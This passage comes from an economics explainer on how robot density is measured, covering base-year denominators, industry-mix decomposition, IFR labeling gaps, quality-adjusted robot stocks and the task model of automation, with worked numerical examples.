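The base-year column changes only when factories add robots. Layoffs, agency contracts and shorter hours don't affect it, because the denominator was fixed before they happened. This is why economists who estimate robots' effect on local jobs base their exposure measures on employment in a base year. In the three-region example, a density based on the original workforce would stay at 200 in every region, and the false link between robots and job losses would disappear.

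Using a fixed base year for the denominator does not correct errors in that year's worker count. If the IFR had fixed China's workforce at the mistaken count of 37 million, every later density figure would have had the same error. The base year also has to come before the automation under study, or the denominator will already reflect some of the jobs lost to robots.

Growth distorts base-year density. Suppose an industry doubles in size by building copies of its existing plants, with the same number of robots per worker in each. Its ordinary density stays at 200, but its base-year density rises to 400, although production is no more automated than before. This distortion gets worse the older the base year is, especially in fast-growing economies. Ordinary density is therefore the better measure of how heavily factories use robots now, while base-year density better measures how many robots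 were added for each worker who was there beforehand.

Publishing both base-year density and ordinary density would take little extra work, and dividing the first by the second gives current employment as a share of base-year employment. In the country that lost a million workers, base-year density stays at 200 while ordinary density rises to 250, so employment is 80% of its original level.

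## How much does a country's mix of industries matter?

Even with a perfect count of workers, two countries can have very different robot densities although their factories are equally automated. Car makers use many more robots per worker than clothing makers, so a country with many car workers has a high average. National density is a weighted sum of the densities of its industries:

*D* = Σ *s*ᵢ × *d*ᵢ

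Here *D* is the national density, *d*ᵢ is the density of industry *i*, and *s*ᵢ is that industry's share of all manufacturing workers.

Suppose car makers everywhere have 1,000 robots per 10,000 workers, and all other factories have 100. A country with 20% of its factory workers in car making has a density of 0.20 × 1,000 + 0.80 × 100 = 280. A country with 5% in car making has a density of 0.05 × 1,000 + 0.95 × 100 = 145. The first country's density is nearly twice the second's, even though car makers have the same number of robots per worker in both countries, and so do other factories.

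### Splitting a difference in two

With industry figures for both countries, anyone can split the gap between them into a part due to the mix of industries and a part due to differences within industries:

mix part = Σ (difference in *s*ᵢ) × (average of the two *d*ᵢ)

within-industry part = Σ (difference in *d*ᵢ) × (average of the two *s*ᵢ)

The parts add up exactly to the difference in density. In the example, the mix part is 135, which is the whole gap, and the within-industry part is zero.

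The same formulas work for one country in two different years. The country below automates both of its industries further, while car making shrinks.

| | Year 1 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Density in car making | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| Density in other factories | 100 | 120 |
| Car making's share of factory workers | 20% | 12% |
| National density | 280 | 238 |

National density falls by 42, although every industry has more robots per worker than before. The increases within industries add 33, and the change in the mix of industries subtracts 75.

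The share of a robot density gap attributed to industry mix depends on how finely the statistics divide industries. If "car making" combines heavily automated assembly plants with seat makers that sew by hand, a country that specializes in seats will seem to lag in robot use within the industry. With finer categories, that gap would count as a difference in industry mix.

The mix part of the split also includes some of the effect of automation. If a car industry replaces a third of its workers with machines, its robot density rises and its share of employment falls, which changes the mix.

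### How uneven adoption is

*Robots at Work?* (Bekhtiar, Bittschi and Sellner, 2021) compares robots per million hours worked in 14 sectors. The last column below converts the paper's 2007 figures to a measure closer to ordinary robot density, assuming that a full-time worker works 1,800 hours a year.

| Sector | Robots per million hours, 1993 | Robots per million hours, 2007 | Robots per 10,000 full-time workers, 2007 (approximate) |
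|---|---|---|---|
| Transport equipment | 5.36 | 13.42 | 242 |
| Chemicals | 1.16 | 4.50 | 81 |
| Metal | 2.37 | 4.04 | 73 |
| Electronics | 0.95 | 2.26 | 41 |
| Food | 0.34 | 1.55 | 28 |
| Textiles | 0.12 | 0.42 | 8 |
| Paper | 0.06 | 0.20 | 4 |
| Agriculture | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.7 |
| Construction | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.5 |

Makers of transport equipment had 32 times as many robots per hour of work as textile makers and about 450 times as many as builders. These figures are simple averages across countries, in which a small country counts as much as Germany, so they describe the ranking of industries better than the level of robot use in any one country.

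Robot density grew just as unevenly. From 1993 to 2007, manufacturing and mining gained an average of 1.8 robots per million hours worked, while the other sectors gained 0.03. The economists' estimates of how robots affect wages and employment therefore change when they leave out the sectors with almost no robots.

Electronics has caught up since then, at least in purchases. Müller gives these worldwide installations by customer industry:

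| Industry | 2023 | 2024 | Change | Share in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronics | 125,804 | 128,899 | +2% | 24% |
| Automotive | 135,461 | 126,088 | −7% | 23% |
| Metal and machinery | 76,831 | 88,777 | +16% | 16% |
| Plastics and chemicals | 22,402 | 26,491 | +18% | 5% |
| Food | 14,685 | 20,792 | +42% | 4% |
| All others | 74,838 | 77,752 | +4% | 14% |
| Unspecified | 91,281 | 73,277 | −20% | 14% |

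A large share of purchases does not mean a high density, because an industry may buy many robots simply by being large.

The shares also vary widely between countries. In China, electronics makers took 27% of the robots installed in 2025 and car makers 22%, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). Car makers took 36% of American installations that year, according to a preliminary count by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR). In 2024 their share was 47% in Canada and 63% in Mexico, according to an IFR release on Presseportal.

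One industry can therefore drive a whole country's figures. Brazil installed 38% more robots in 2025 than the year before. The International Federation of Robotics attributes the increase to a 212% jump in installations in the car industry, probably due to Chinese car makers investing there. Those percentages imply that car makers bought about 1,400 more robots than the year before, while all other buyers bought about a tenth fewer.

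### South Korea, Singapore and Germany

The IFR publishes robot density by industry for just over 20 countries, and only for two groups, car making and all other manufacturing, according to the description of its *World Robotics Industrial Robots*. These figures allow a rough test of how much the mix matters at the top of the ranking.

In 2021 the car industry had 2,867 robots per 10,000 workers in South Korea, 1,500 in Germany, 1,457 in the United States and 1,422 in Japan, according to IFR figures published by IREI, an investment publisher. Across all manufacturing that year, the IFR reported densities of 1,000 in South Korea, 397 in Germany and 274 in the United States.

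German and American car makers are almost equally automated, so differences between them explain little of the 123-point gap in robot density between the two countries. If car making employs 12% of German factory workers and 8% of American ones, which is roughly right, then the density in other factories is about 247 in Germany and 171 in the United States. Germany's larger car industry then accounts for 51 points of the gap, or about 40%, and differences in density within industries account for the other 72.

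The share of factory workers who make cars cannot explain South Korea's lead over Germany in robot density. If each German industry kept its current density, about 60% of the country's factory workers would have to make cars for Germany to reach 1,000 robots per 10,000 workers. The required share stays between 57% and 64% for any assumed starting share between 5% and 20%. Korean car plants have nearly twice as many robots per worker as German ones, and Korea's other factories also have a higher density than Germany's.

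Those other factories include South Korea's large electronics industry, so some of the remaining gap probably comes from differences in industry mix that a comparison of two broad groups doesn't show. An undercount of Korean factory workers would also raise the measured density of every industry.

Singapore is harder to assess. The IFR's *Robot Density Surges in Europe, Asia and Americas* attributes Singapore's second place to its small factory workforce, but density already adjusts for workforce size. A small workforce means Singapore needs few robots to reach 818 per 10,000 workers, but it doesn't explain why the country has so many robots per worker.

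The better explanation is that Singapore's factories specialize in chips and other electronics, and the wafer handlers in chip plants count as industrial robots. Singapore's small size matters in a different way, because a few plants can change the average. If Singapore has 400,000 factory workers, a new chip plant with 2,000 robots and 4,000 workers would raise its density from 818 to 859 robots per 10,000 workers. The same plant in Germany would raise density by about 3.

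Germany's robot density depends heavily on its car industry, which is still the country's largest user of robots, though the International Federation of Robotics reports that the industry's share is falling. If car makers cut jobs faster than other German factories do, the mix part will lower the national figure, as in the ten-year example, even while each industry keeps adding robots.

### Robots without an industry

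All of these calculations require knowing which industry each robot works in, but that information is often missing. Jurkat and colleagues found that from 1993 to 2019, an average of 45.2% of a country's robot stock had no industry label. Small markets raise that average. In Western and Northern Europe it was 27.9%, and the share has dropped sharply since 2005. Breakdowns by industry for the whole period exist for only eight countries, all European, so they leave out South Korea, Japan and the United States.

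The usual remedy is to spread the unlabeled robots across industries in proportion to the labeled ones. For the world's 2024 installations, this would raise the automotive share from 23% to 27%. If every unlabeled robot had gone to a car maker, the share would be 37%. The proportional method is accurate only if labels are missing at random, which is unlikely. Robots sold through retailers are the most likely to be unlabeled, and car makers usually buy directly from robot suppliers or through well-known integrators. The method therefore probably assigns too many robots to the automotive industry.

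Better labeling can also look like growth. Total installations hardly changed between 2023 and 2024, but those with no industry specified fell by 18,000 robots, while those in named industries rose by about 19,000. The reported 42% increase in food makers' robot purchases in 2024 may well be real, but some of it could be robots that suppliers would have left unlabeled a year earlier.

Some robots also lose their specific industry label because the IFR does not publish figures from fewer than four companies. It moves these robots to a broader class and shows a zero in the original one. Robots sold to drug makers, for example, go first to "chemical products, unspecified". If that class also has too few companies, they go to "all other manufacturing branches", and if necessary to "unspecified".

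If three suppliers sell 200 robots a year to a country's drug makers, the published number is zero. If a fourth supplier sells them one robot the next year, the number rises to 201. The IFR did not revise its data from before 2014, so an industry can seem to stop buying robots in 2014 when only the reporting rule has changed. Müller explains that for some small markets, the IFR publishes the industry breakdown only for a group of countries, such as Australia and New Zealand.

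### Car parts in the wrong column

Calculating robot density for an industry also requires a count of that industry's workers, but official employment statistics define industries differently from the IFR. They mostly follow the United Nations' International Standard Industrial Classification (ISIC). The IFR bases its classes on ISIC but puts almost everything that goes into a car under "automotive", including tires, plastic bumpers and windshields, which ISIC puts under rubber and plastics or under glass.

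If a car industry has 100,000 workers and 10,000 robots by ISIC's definition, its density is 1,000 robots per 10,000 workers. But the IFR also counts robots in factories that make tires and bumpers as automotive. If there are 2,000 of those, dividing the IFR's automotive robots by the official number of car workers gives a density of 1,200. The plastics industry will look less automated than it is, because its official worker count still includes the people who make bumpers, while the IFR counts the robots in their factories as automotive.

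Jurkat and colleagues recommend moving the robots that make rubber, plastic and glass car parts to the ISIC industries for those products before calculating robot density. Car batteries would still be mismatched, because the IFR lists them among automotive parts and ISIC places them in electrical equipment. This mismatch grows as car makers switch to electric vehicles.

### Rankings adjusted for wages

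Some analysts adjust the rankings for wages instead of industries. A robot pays for itself sooner where labor costs more, so rich countries should have more robots. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, compares each country's robot density with the density expected from its wages.

The method described in ITIF's *Robots and International Economic Development* (2021) uses the average total pay of manufacturing workers to estimate how many months a robot takes to pay for itself, and from that an expected rate of adoption. TechHQ's *How are global markets living up to expectations in robotics?* lists the assumptions: a robot system costs $250,000 and runs two shifts a day, five days a week, 50 weeks a year.

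Brink News' *Asia Leads in Industrial Robot Adoption* gives a payback time of 15 months for South Korea, where annual pay was $45,960. The country had 710 robots per 10,000 workers, 2.4 times the expected number, so the expected number was about 296. Recovering $250,000 in 15 months requires savings of $200,000 a year. If wages are the only saving, each system must replace a little over four workers, or about two per shift in a factory with two shifts. With only one shift, the payback time would be 30 months.

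Adjusting for wages changes the ranking considerably. In ITIF's *Which Nations Really Lead in Industrial Robot Adoption?* (2018), the United States ranked seventh by ordinary density but 16th after the adjustment, with 49% fewer robots than expected. Thailand had 159% more than expected, China 153% more and Mexico 16% more. India, Brazil and Russia fell far short of even the low rates their wages predicted. ITIF's *Chinese Manufacturers Use 12 Times More Robots Than US Manufacturers* (2023) put China at 8 times the expected rate, South Korea at 4.8, Taiwan at 3.2, Singapore at 2.8 and the United States at 0.7.

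The Chinese figure of 8 times the expected rate relies on the old count of Chinese factory workers. The IFR was still using that count in September 2025, and it made China's density for 2024 about 3.4 times the revised figure. Dividing 8 by the same factor puts China at about 2.3 times the expected rate, behind South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore. China's ratio would still be more than three times the American one, which supports ITIF's point that the United States lags, but not the factor of 12 in the title.

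Adjusting for wages also doesn't correct for the mix of industries. The two countries in the first example have densities of 280 and 145 with identical technology. If they also pay identical wages and both have an expected density of 200, one is 40% above it and the other 28% below. Mexico's modest lead over its expected rate could come entirely from its car plants. The average wage is a poor guide to the payback time there too, since a car maker compares the price of a robot with what its own workers earn.

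A wage-adjusted ranking can help show whether something other than labor costs, such as subsidies, is encouraging firms to buy robots. It is less useful for measuring labor substitution, because high wages are one of the main reasons firms replace workers with machines. A robot bought to avoid high wages replaces as much work as one bought with a subsidy.

### The workers outside manufacturing

The headline robot density figure leaves out most workers in every country. The American figure covers 12.8 million factory workers out of about 160 million people with jobs, so it leaves out 92%. The German figure leaves out about 86% of workers and the Chinese figure 83%. Worldwide, the IFR's calculation covers about 350 million of roughly 3.6 billion workers and leaves out some 90%.

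Manufacturing robot density seems to count robots outside manufacturing but not the workers there, so each of these robots raises the figure. The American figure matches official factory employment only when the numerator is the entire robot stock, including robots in laboratories and on building sites. There are few robots outside manufacturing so far, but the International Federation of Robotics attributes part of the growth in American installations in 2025 to these sectors.

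Dividing the 2024 robot stock by all workers gives about 137 robots per 10,000 workers in South Korea, 61 in Germany, 28 in China and 25 in the United States. China is slightly ahead of the United States on this measure because a larger share of its people work in factories.

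## Is every robot worth the same?

Even after correcting the worker count and the industry mix, the numerator of robot density is still a problem. The operational stock counts every robot as one unit, whatever its size, speed or age, which Jurkat and colleagues call a drawback of the entire IFR database.

Prices give a first idea of how much robots differ. In *Measuring Robot Quality*, Fujiwara, Kimoto and colleagues (2021) compared Japanese prices from 1990 to 2018 and found that robots for measurement and inspection cost about 12 times as much as robots that tighten screws.

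Countries also buy different kinds of robots. The average price of a robot in 2019, calculated by dividing the IFR's market values by the number of robots sold, was about $53,000 in North America, $50,000 in Germany, $32,000 in China and $22,000 in South Korea. South Korea's robot density in 2025 was 2.3 times Germany's, but if the average robot in South Korea is worth 44% as much as one in Germany, the two countries have about the same value of robots per worker. This estimate is rough because it applies one year's prices to robots bought over 12 years. Prices in South Korea may also be low for reasons other than quality, such as competition among sellers.

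### Counting in efficiency units

The alternative is a stock in *efficiency units*, which weights each year's installations by the quality of that year's robots:

*E* = Σ *q*ᵥ × *N*ᵥ

Here *N*ᵥ is the number of robots from year *v* still in use, and *q*ᵥ is their quality relative to robots from a base year.

Suppose a factory uses 100 robots from 2005, 100 from 2015 and 100 from 2025, with a quality of 1, 1.5 and 2.5. It has 300 robots but 100 + 150 + 250 = 500 efficiency units, so its robots are as capable as 500 robots from 2005. (Under the 12-year rule, the IFR would no longer count the oldest 100.)

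If the factory replaces its oldest robots with 100 new ones, it still has 300 robots, and its density stays the same. Its efficiency units rise by 30%, to 650. If it needs no extra capability, it can instead replace the 100 old robots with 40 new ones. The number of robots then falls by a fifth, to 240, but they can do as much as before.

The total of 500 depends on the base year. With 2025 as the base, the same 300 robots count as 200 efficiency units. Only comparisons between years, factories or countries are meaningful, so a density in efficiency units can't be read as the number of machines per 10,000 workers.

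### Inferring quality from prices

Economists infer the quality of robots from two price indices, because nobody tests robots from every year side by side. The unadjusted index tracks the average price that buyers pay for a robot, while the quality-adjusted index tracks the price of a robot of constant quality.

quality = unadjusted price index ÷ quality-adjusted price index

If the average price stays at $50,000 while the price of a robot of fixed quality drops to $25,000, buyers must be getting robots that are twice as good.

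The IFR published both kinds of index for 1990 to 2005. Five multinational manufacturers gave it list prices for two specified models each year. The IFR treated 20% of a robot as its control unit, 40% as mechanical parts that improve over time and 40% as parts that don't, such as the casing. It used US computer prices for the control unit. For the improving parts, it tracked payload, reach, speed and accuracy, and assumed that costs rise in proportion to improvements in these measures.

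According to Graetz and Michaels, robot prices in six rich countries fell by about half between 1990 and 2005, or by about 80% after adjusting for quality. Dividing 0.5 by 0.2 gives 2.5, so the average robot sold in 2005 was about two and a half times as good as one sold in 1990, an improvement of about 6% a year.

The IFR's yearly figures suggest that most of the improvement in robot quality came early. Quality grew by about 8.7% a year until 1999 and by only 2.2% a year from then to 2005. The IFR also switched manufacturer surveys around 2000 and joined the two series, which may account for some of the slowdown. It later stopped producing the indices, partly because they took so much work.

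### Did Japanese prices fall faster than American ones?

Estimates seem to differ widely between countries. Cette, Spiezia and Nobile, in *The contribution of robots to productivity and GDP growth in advanced economies*, report that quality-adjusted robot prices fell by 11.1% a year in the United States between 1990 and 2005 and by 28.6% a year in Japan.

The American figure matches the IFR's index, which dropped from 100 to 17 in 15 years. The Japanese figure, 28.6%, is probably the total fall over the 15 years, or about 2.2% a year, in which case Japanese prices fell much more slowly than American ones. It can hardly be an annual rate, because a robot that cost $100,000 in 1990 would then have cost about $640 in 2005. The Bank of Japan's index, which Fujiwara and colleagues plot, was still above half its 1990 level in 2018.

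Exchange rates explain little of this difference, because the IFR index that holds them fixed still fell 9.6% a year. The method of adjusting for quality probably explains more. In 2008 the Bank of Japan treated 38% of model changes in general-purpose machinery, the group that includes robots, as involving no change in quality. It valued another 48% by what the improvement cost the manufacturer. An improvement that costs the manufacturer little, such as better software, would hardly affect an index built this way.

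### Has quality stopped improving?

Fujiwara and colleagues used the Bank of Japan's index to measure robot quality in Japan. They calculated the unadjusted price by dividing sales by the number of robots in each combination of industry and application, using data from the Japan Robot Association. A few very expensive robots can distort this average, so they calculated it in 12 ways. Six "narrow" measures limit the influence of outliers and of changes in the mix of robots, and six "broad" measures include both.

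Quality grew by about 1% a year in the 2000s on both sets of measures. In the 2010s it fell by an average of 2.9% a year on the narrow measures and 1.2% on the broad ones. Fujiwara and colleagues estimate the slowdown at about 3 percentage points a year.

The published figures contain a mistake, although it doesn't change that conclusion. For four of the narrow measures, the reported slowdown is identical to the growth rate in the 2010s, as if quality had not grown at all in the 2000s. If the growth rates are right, the average slowdown on the narrow measures is about 4.1 points, not the 3.3 given in the paper. The average for all 12 measures is 3.1.

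These figures describe the average robot sold, so quality can fall even though manufacturers can still build their older models. Fujiwara and colleagues conclude that cheaper robots of lower quality have been spreading. Even the narrow measures could reflect a shift towards simpler models within one application, because the data don't identify individual models.

The slowdown makes it harder to estimate the current robot stock in efficiency units. *The contribution of industrial robots to labor productivity growth and economic convergence* (Eder, Koller and Mahlberg, 2022) multiplies installations in 36 countries by a quality index based on the IFR's prices. Because those prices end in 2005, the paper extends the index to 2019 along a straight line. A line through the IFR's values for 1990 and 2005 puts quality in 2018 at about 3.7 times its 1990 level. Using the broad Japanese growth rates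 after 2005 instead gives about 2.3 times.

Eder and colleagues then estimated how much the growth in robots per hour worked would alone have raised labor productivity between 1999 and 2019. The average was 10.9% with quality adjustment and 10.0% without. In the 19 developed countries, it was 2.6% with adjustment and 1.7% without, so the adjustment added only 0.9 percentage points but raised the estimate by about half.

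### How much do robots add to growth?

*Growth accounting* divides economic growth into the contributions of labor, of each type of capital and of total factor productivity (TFP), the growth that the measured inputs don't explain. The contribution of robots as capital is

robots' share of GDP × growth in robot capital per hour worked

Robots' share of GDP is what it would cost to rent all the robots for a year, divided by GDP. Few firms rent robots, so economists estimate the rental cost, which they call the *user cost*:

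user cost = price × (interest rate + depreciation rate − rate of price change)

Suppose a robot costs $50,000, the interest rate is 3%, depreciation is 10% and robot prices are falling by 8% a year. The user cost is then 21% of the price, or $10,500 a year. Falling prices add to the cost because the owner's robot loses value as better ones become cheaper.

Cette and colleagues estimated the contribution of robots in 29 advanced economies from 1960 to 2022. One of their two methods values robots at the IFR's average prices and adjusts for quality with a US price index for information processing equipment. That index fell by 70% between 1990 and 2005, fairly close to the 80% fall for robots.

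The second method starts from Graetz and Michaels' estimate of how much labor productivity rises when industries add robots. Cette and colleagues attribute about a quarter of that gain to robots as capital and the rest to TFP. The table gives the contributions in percentage points of annual growth.

| | Method 1, capital only | Method 2, capital only | Method 2, capital and TFP |
|---|---|---|---|
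| Germany, 1995–2005 | 0.0088 | 0.15 | 0.63 |
| Germany, 2005–2022 | 0.0036 | 0.14 | 0.57 |
| United States, 2005–2022 | 0.0011 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Euro area, 2005–2022 | 0.0021 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| Japan, 1975–1995 | 0.0001 | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| Japan, 1995–2005 | 0.0001 | −0.03 | −0.12 |

The fair comparison is between the first two columns, because the first method leaves out TFP. The second method's estimate is 17 times the first's for Germany in 1995–2005 and 36 times the first's for the United States in 2005–2022.

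Cette and colleagues offer three reasons for the gap. The price index may understate how much robots have improved, although they doubt that this error is large enough to explain the gap. They think a more important reason is that the IFR's average prices undervalue the stock of robots. Graetz and Michaels may also have overestimated the effect of robots on productivity. Bekhtiar and colleagues cut that estimate roughly in half by leaving out industries with hardly any robots, and other economists found that the effect more than halved in the second decade of the data.

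A rough correction narrows the gap. If the IFR's price covers only a third of what a working robot system costs, the first method's results should be three times as large. If the productivity effect is half of what Graetz and Michaels estimated, the second method's results should be half as large. Together, these changes would shrink the gap from a factor of 17 to about 3 in Germany and from 36 to about 6 in the United States.

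The first method's results for Japan are hard to believe. Japan had more robots per hour worked than Germany until 2011, yet the method puts its contribution for 1975–1995 at a twentieth of Germany's. The calculation may have divided a robot stock valued in dollars by GDP in yen, but that is a guess.

Accounting for robot quality can also change the direction of a result, as in Japan. The number of robots per hour worked fell there between 1998 and 2003, so the second method, which counts machines, gives a negative contribution for 1995–2005. The first method gives a tiny positive one, probably because it treats newer robots as better and the improvement outweighed the fall in numbers.

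### What the price of a robot leaves out

A robot arm is useless until somebody adds a gripper, safety equipment and software and fits it into the production line. Jurkat and colleagues cite the IFR's estimate that the robot makes up only about a third of the cost of the whole system. If the price of a $50,000 robot in a $150,000 system falls by half, the cost of the system falls by only 17%. The price index therefore overstates how much cheaper it has become to automate a task.

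Integration costs also differ between factories. A carmaker that installs 200 identical welding cells can spread the engineering work over all of them, while a small firm may have to pay for all of it to install one robot. The statistics record the same price and quality for both robots, but the carmaker can afford to automate tasks that the small firm leaves to people.

A robot's price also doesn't reflect how many hours it works. A robot that runs one eight-hour shift, five days a week for 50 weeks, works 2,000 hours a year. The same model running around the clock, also for 50 weeks, works 8,400 hours and could do the work of four times as many people. Both count equally in the stock, even when it is measured in efficiency units. A factory that adds a night shift gets more work from its robots without any change in installations or density.

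### New software for old robots

Measuring robots in efficiency units assumes that a robot's quality is fixed in the year a firm buys it. This assumption is doubtful because the firm can later improve the robot by upgrading its software.

Suppose a firm installed 100 robot arms in 2020 to pick identical parts from trays. In 2026 it adds cameras and AI control software that let the arms pick mixed parts out of bins, a job that 30 people used to do. The firm has bought no new robots, so its installations are zero, its stock is still 100, and its efficiency units don't change. Its robot density rises only if the 30 workers leave.

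The price-based estimates miss such upgrades too. Fujiwara, Kimoto and colleagues (2022) caution in *Measuring robot quality*, a shorter article on their results, that they did not measure how advances in software widen the range of jobs robots can do. A robot whose hardware has hardly improved since 2010 may still have become much more useful.

How much more useful one robot is than another depends largely on reliability. Researchers usually test robots in short trials and reset the scene before each attempt, but a factory robot has to deal with whatever the last job left behind. Holiday Robotics calculated in *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026) that a robot that succeeds at 95% of its jobs completes 20 in a row only 36% of the time, compared with 82% for one that succeeds at 99%. The calculation assumes that one failure doesn't make another more likely. On the same assumption, Amazon's Vulcan arm,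 which succeeded in 91% of its attempts in early 2025, would complete 20 in a row about 15% of the time.

Reliability affects how much labor a robot saves, because somebody usually has to deal with the failures. If a robot does 500 jobs per shift and a worker needs five minutes to clear each failure, the worker spends about two hours per shift on failures at a 95% success rate and 25 minutes at 99%. A software update that made this improvement would save more than an hour and a half of work per shift on each robot, but the saving would not appear in robot statistics.

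There is still little evidence of how AI-controlled robots perform over a whole shift. Holiday Robotics built a simulation of seven industrial tasks that records a robot's failures, speed and energy use as it does one job after another without a reset. The company tried the tests with scripted movements but had not yet compared different AI control systems over long runs. Such comparisons would be a better guide to the value of an upgrade than the price of the arm is.

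### Why better robots may not replace more workers

Even a perfect quality index would not measure labor substitution, because many improvements barely affect how many people a robot replaces. A robot that places welds twice as accurately makes a better car door but still replaces the same welder. A cheap, simple arm that unloads a press may replace the same operator as an expensive one. So, as Fujiwara and colleagues point out, the spread of cheaper robots doesn't necessarily weaken the effect of robots on jobs.

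Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito (2022), in *Robots and Employment*, make a similar distinction in a model of how firms divide tasks between robots and people. The model ranks tasks by how well they suit robots. Robots do every task up to a technological frontier and can't do any beyond it. Cheaper robots lower the cost of the tasks they already do but don't move the frontier, so workers lose no tasks. Workers lose tasks when the frontier moves and robots can do something new.

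The result depends on robots already being the cheaper choice for every task they can do. That isn't true of a small workshop that could use a robot but can't justify the expense, and there a fall in price can shift tasks from people to machines. Adachi and colleagues also can't observe the frontier directly, so they use falling prices as a stand-in, reasoning that technical progress lowers prices and widens what robots can do. Their estimates, which show employment in Japanese industries rising as robot prices fell, therefore combine the effects of lower prices and wider capabilities.

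The IFR's *The Impact of Robots* (2026) says that automation creates jobs by raising productivity, though the IFR represents companies that sell robots. Even if that is right, higher productivity doesn't show how many tasks robots took over.

Suppose that in the factory with 300 robots, each robot from 2005 took over the work of two people, each robot from 2015 took over the work of one, and the robots from 2025 do precision work that no person ever did there. Together, the robots have taken over the work of 300 people. Assuming two workers per robot would give an estimate of 600, and assuming two workers per efficiency unit would give 1,000. Adjusting for quality makes the estimate worse here because it gives the most weight to the 2025 robots, which replaced nobody.

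## Does rising density mean workers have lost tasks?

In the factory with 300 robots, the number of workers each robot replaced depended on the job it did. The economists Daron Acemoglu of MIT and Pascual Restrepo of Yale have studied automation this way since the 2010s, asking which tasks people do and which machines do. Their *task model* separates the loss of tasks from other causes of job losses, and makes it easier to see how a count of robots relates to each.

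### How the task model works

Making a car door involves pressing the panel, welding it, painting it and inspecting it. In the model, a firm gives each task to a worker or a machine, whichever does it more cheaply.

Suppose a painter earns $30 an hour and paints 10 panels an hour, so each panel costs $3. A robot costs $40 an hour, including its purchase price spread over its working life, and paints 20 panels an hour, so each costs $2. The firm uses the robot for painting. An inspector who earns the same wage checks 30 panels an hour, at $1 each. A robot with a camera also costs $40 an hour but checks only 20 panels, at $2 each, so the inspector keeps the job.

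Tasks can be ranked from those that suit machines best to those that suit people best, with a line dividing the tasks machines do from the tasks people do. Automation moves that line. *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2025) gives the examples of welding and painting robots, which arrived in the 1980s and 1990s, and business software that could do clerks' work. The line can also move because machines get cheaper or wages rise.

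Older models usually treat technology as making certain workers more productive. Restrepo's lecture slides, *Tasks, Automation, and Wage Inequality*, point out that these models generally imply rising wages for everyone because they don't allow for technology taking over people's work. In the task model, a machine can raise output and still leave some people with fewer tasks.

The effect on the demand for labor has three parts:

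change in labor demand = productivity effect − displacement + reinstatement

When the robot takes over the painting, the displacement effect is the work the painters lose, and the productivity effect depends on how much money the robot saves. If labor makes up 60% of the plant's costs and painting makes up 5% of labor costs, saving a third on painting cuts total costs by 1%. If the robot instead cost $58 an hour, each panel would cost $2.90 to paint, and total costs would fall by only 0.1%. The painters would lose the same work and the plant would own the same number of robots, but the savings that could bring in new orders would be a tenth as large.

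Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, used US industry data to estimate how each of the three parts had changed. They attribute slower employment growth over the previous three decades to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, and to weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth.

### Where the robot count comes in

The model also gives a formula for wages. In its simplest version, in which workers who lose tasks can't take over those of other groups, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022), in the *Supplement to "Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality"*, derive this:

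growth in a group's wage = (growth in output − share of the group's tasks lost) ÷ *λ*

Here *λ* is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. With *λ* at 0.5, a group's wage falls by 6% if output grows by 2% and the group loses 5% of its tasks. The number of robots does not appear in the formula, because the effect on workers depends on the share of tasks they lost, not on how many machines took over those tasks.

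The robots come in when the firm works out how many to buy. If the plant needs 200 panels an hour, 10 robots do the work of 20 painters. Each robot replaces two people because it is twice as fast. Assuming that robots and people work the same hours,

workers replaced per robot = robot's output per hour ÷ worker's output per hour

Density statistics don't provide *k*, a robot's speed relative to a worker's, which differs from task to task. A robot that loads a press as fast as a person has a *k* of 1, while one that welds three times as fast as a welder has a *k* of 3.

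Costs put only a lower limit on *k*. A robot that costs $40 an hour is worth buying if it replaces more than 1.33 workers at $30 an hour, or more than four at $10 an hour. If firms buy robots only to save wages, each robot should therefore replace more workers in low-wage countries, and two countries with the same density could have very different amounts of displacement.

Density can also change without any tasks moving between workers and robots. Robots already do all the painting at the plant, so if it decides to give every panel two coats instead of one, it needs 20 robots instead of 10 but replaces no painters. If it then buys robots that are twice as fast, it needs only 10 again, and density halves without any work returning to people. Acemoglu and Restrepo call improvements in tasks that machines already do *deepening*, and distinguish this from automation.

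### One plant, four cases

A plant has 1,000 workers and 20 robots, a density of 200. Four different things could happen to it next.

- **Robots:** The plant buys 20 more robots, which take over the work of 60 people, and lays those people off.
- **Robots and growth:** The same thing happens, but lower costs bring in orders and the plant adds 120 jobs.
- **Slump:** Customers stop buying, and the plant lays off 300 people without installing any robots.
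- **Software:** The plant installs a program that schedules production and handles orders. It replaces 60 office workers.

| Case | Workers | Robots | Density | Workers whose tasks machines or software took over | Net change in jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 20 | 200 | | |
| Robots | 940 | 40 | 426 | 60 | −60 |
| Robots and growth | 1,060 | 40 | 377 | 60 | +60 |
| Slump | 700 | 20 | 286 | 0 | −300 |
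| Software | 940 | 20 | 213 | 60 | −60 |

The plant in a slump has a higher robot density than the plant with new software, so it looks more automated, but it is the only case in which machines took over no tasks. Workers lost the same tasks in both cases with new robots, but density is 49 points lower in the one with growth.

The software case is the hardest to spot because density rises by only 13 points, and it would not have risen at all if the plant had moved the office workers to other jobs.

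Base-year density, which divides by the original 1,000 workers, is 400 in both cases with new robots and 200 in the slump. But it is also 200 in the software case, because the program that took over the tasks isn't counted as a robot.

### Robots that displace nobody

Some new robots take no work from people, probably most often because they replace old robots. If the plant scraps its 20 robots after eight years and buys 20 new ones, it still has 20 robots. But the IFR's 12-year rule keeps the old ones in the stock for another four years, so the statistics would show 40 robots and a density of 400, the same as if the plant had doubled its robots.

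A robot can also replace a dedicated machine, as when a free-standing arm takes over from a lathe's built-in loader. Car plants that built a single model on special-purpose welding equipment may switch to robots so that they can build several. Robot density then rises, even though the human welders may have left the line decades earlier.

The effect on workers is harder to judge when robots fill vacancies. Suppose the plant has 1,000 workers and 60 jobs it can't fill, and it buys 20 robots to do that work. Density doubles to 400 and nobody is laid off. In the task model this is still displacement, because machines now do work that the firm wanted people to do. Whether anybody is worse off depends on what the plant would have done without robots. If it would have raised pay until people applied, somebody missed out on a better-paid job. If nobody would have applied at any wage the plant could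 afford, the robots let it take orders it would otherwise have turned away, and its existing workers may well be better off.

### Robots that come because workers are scarce

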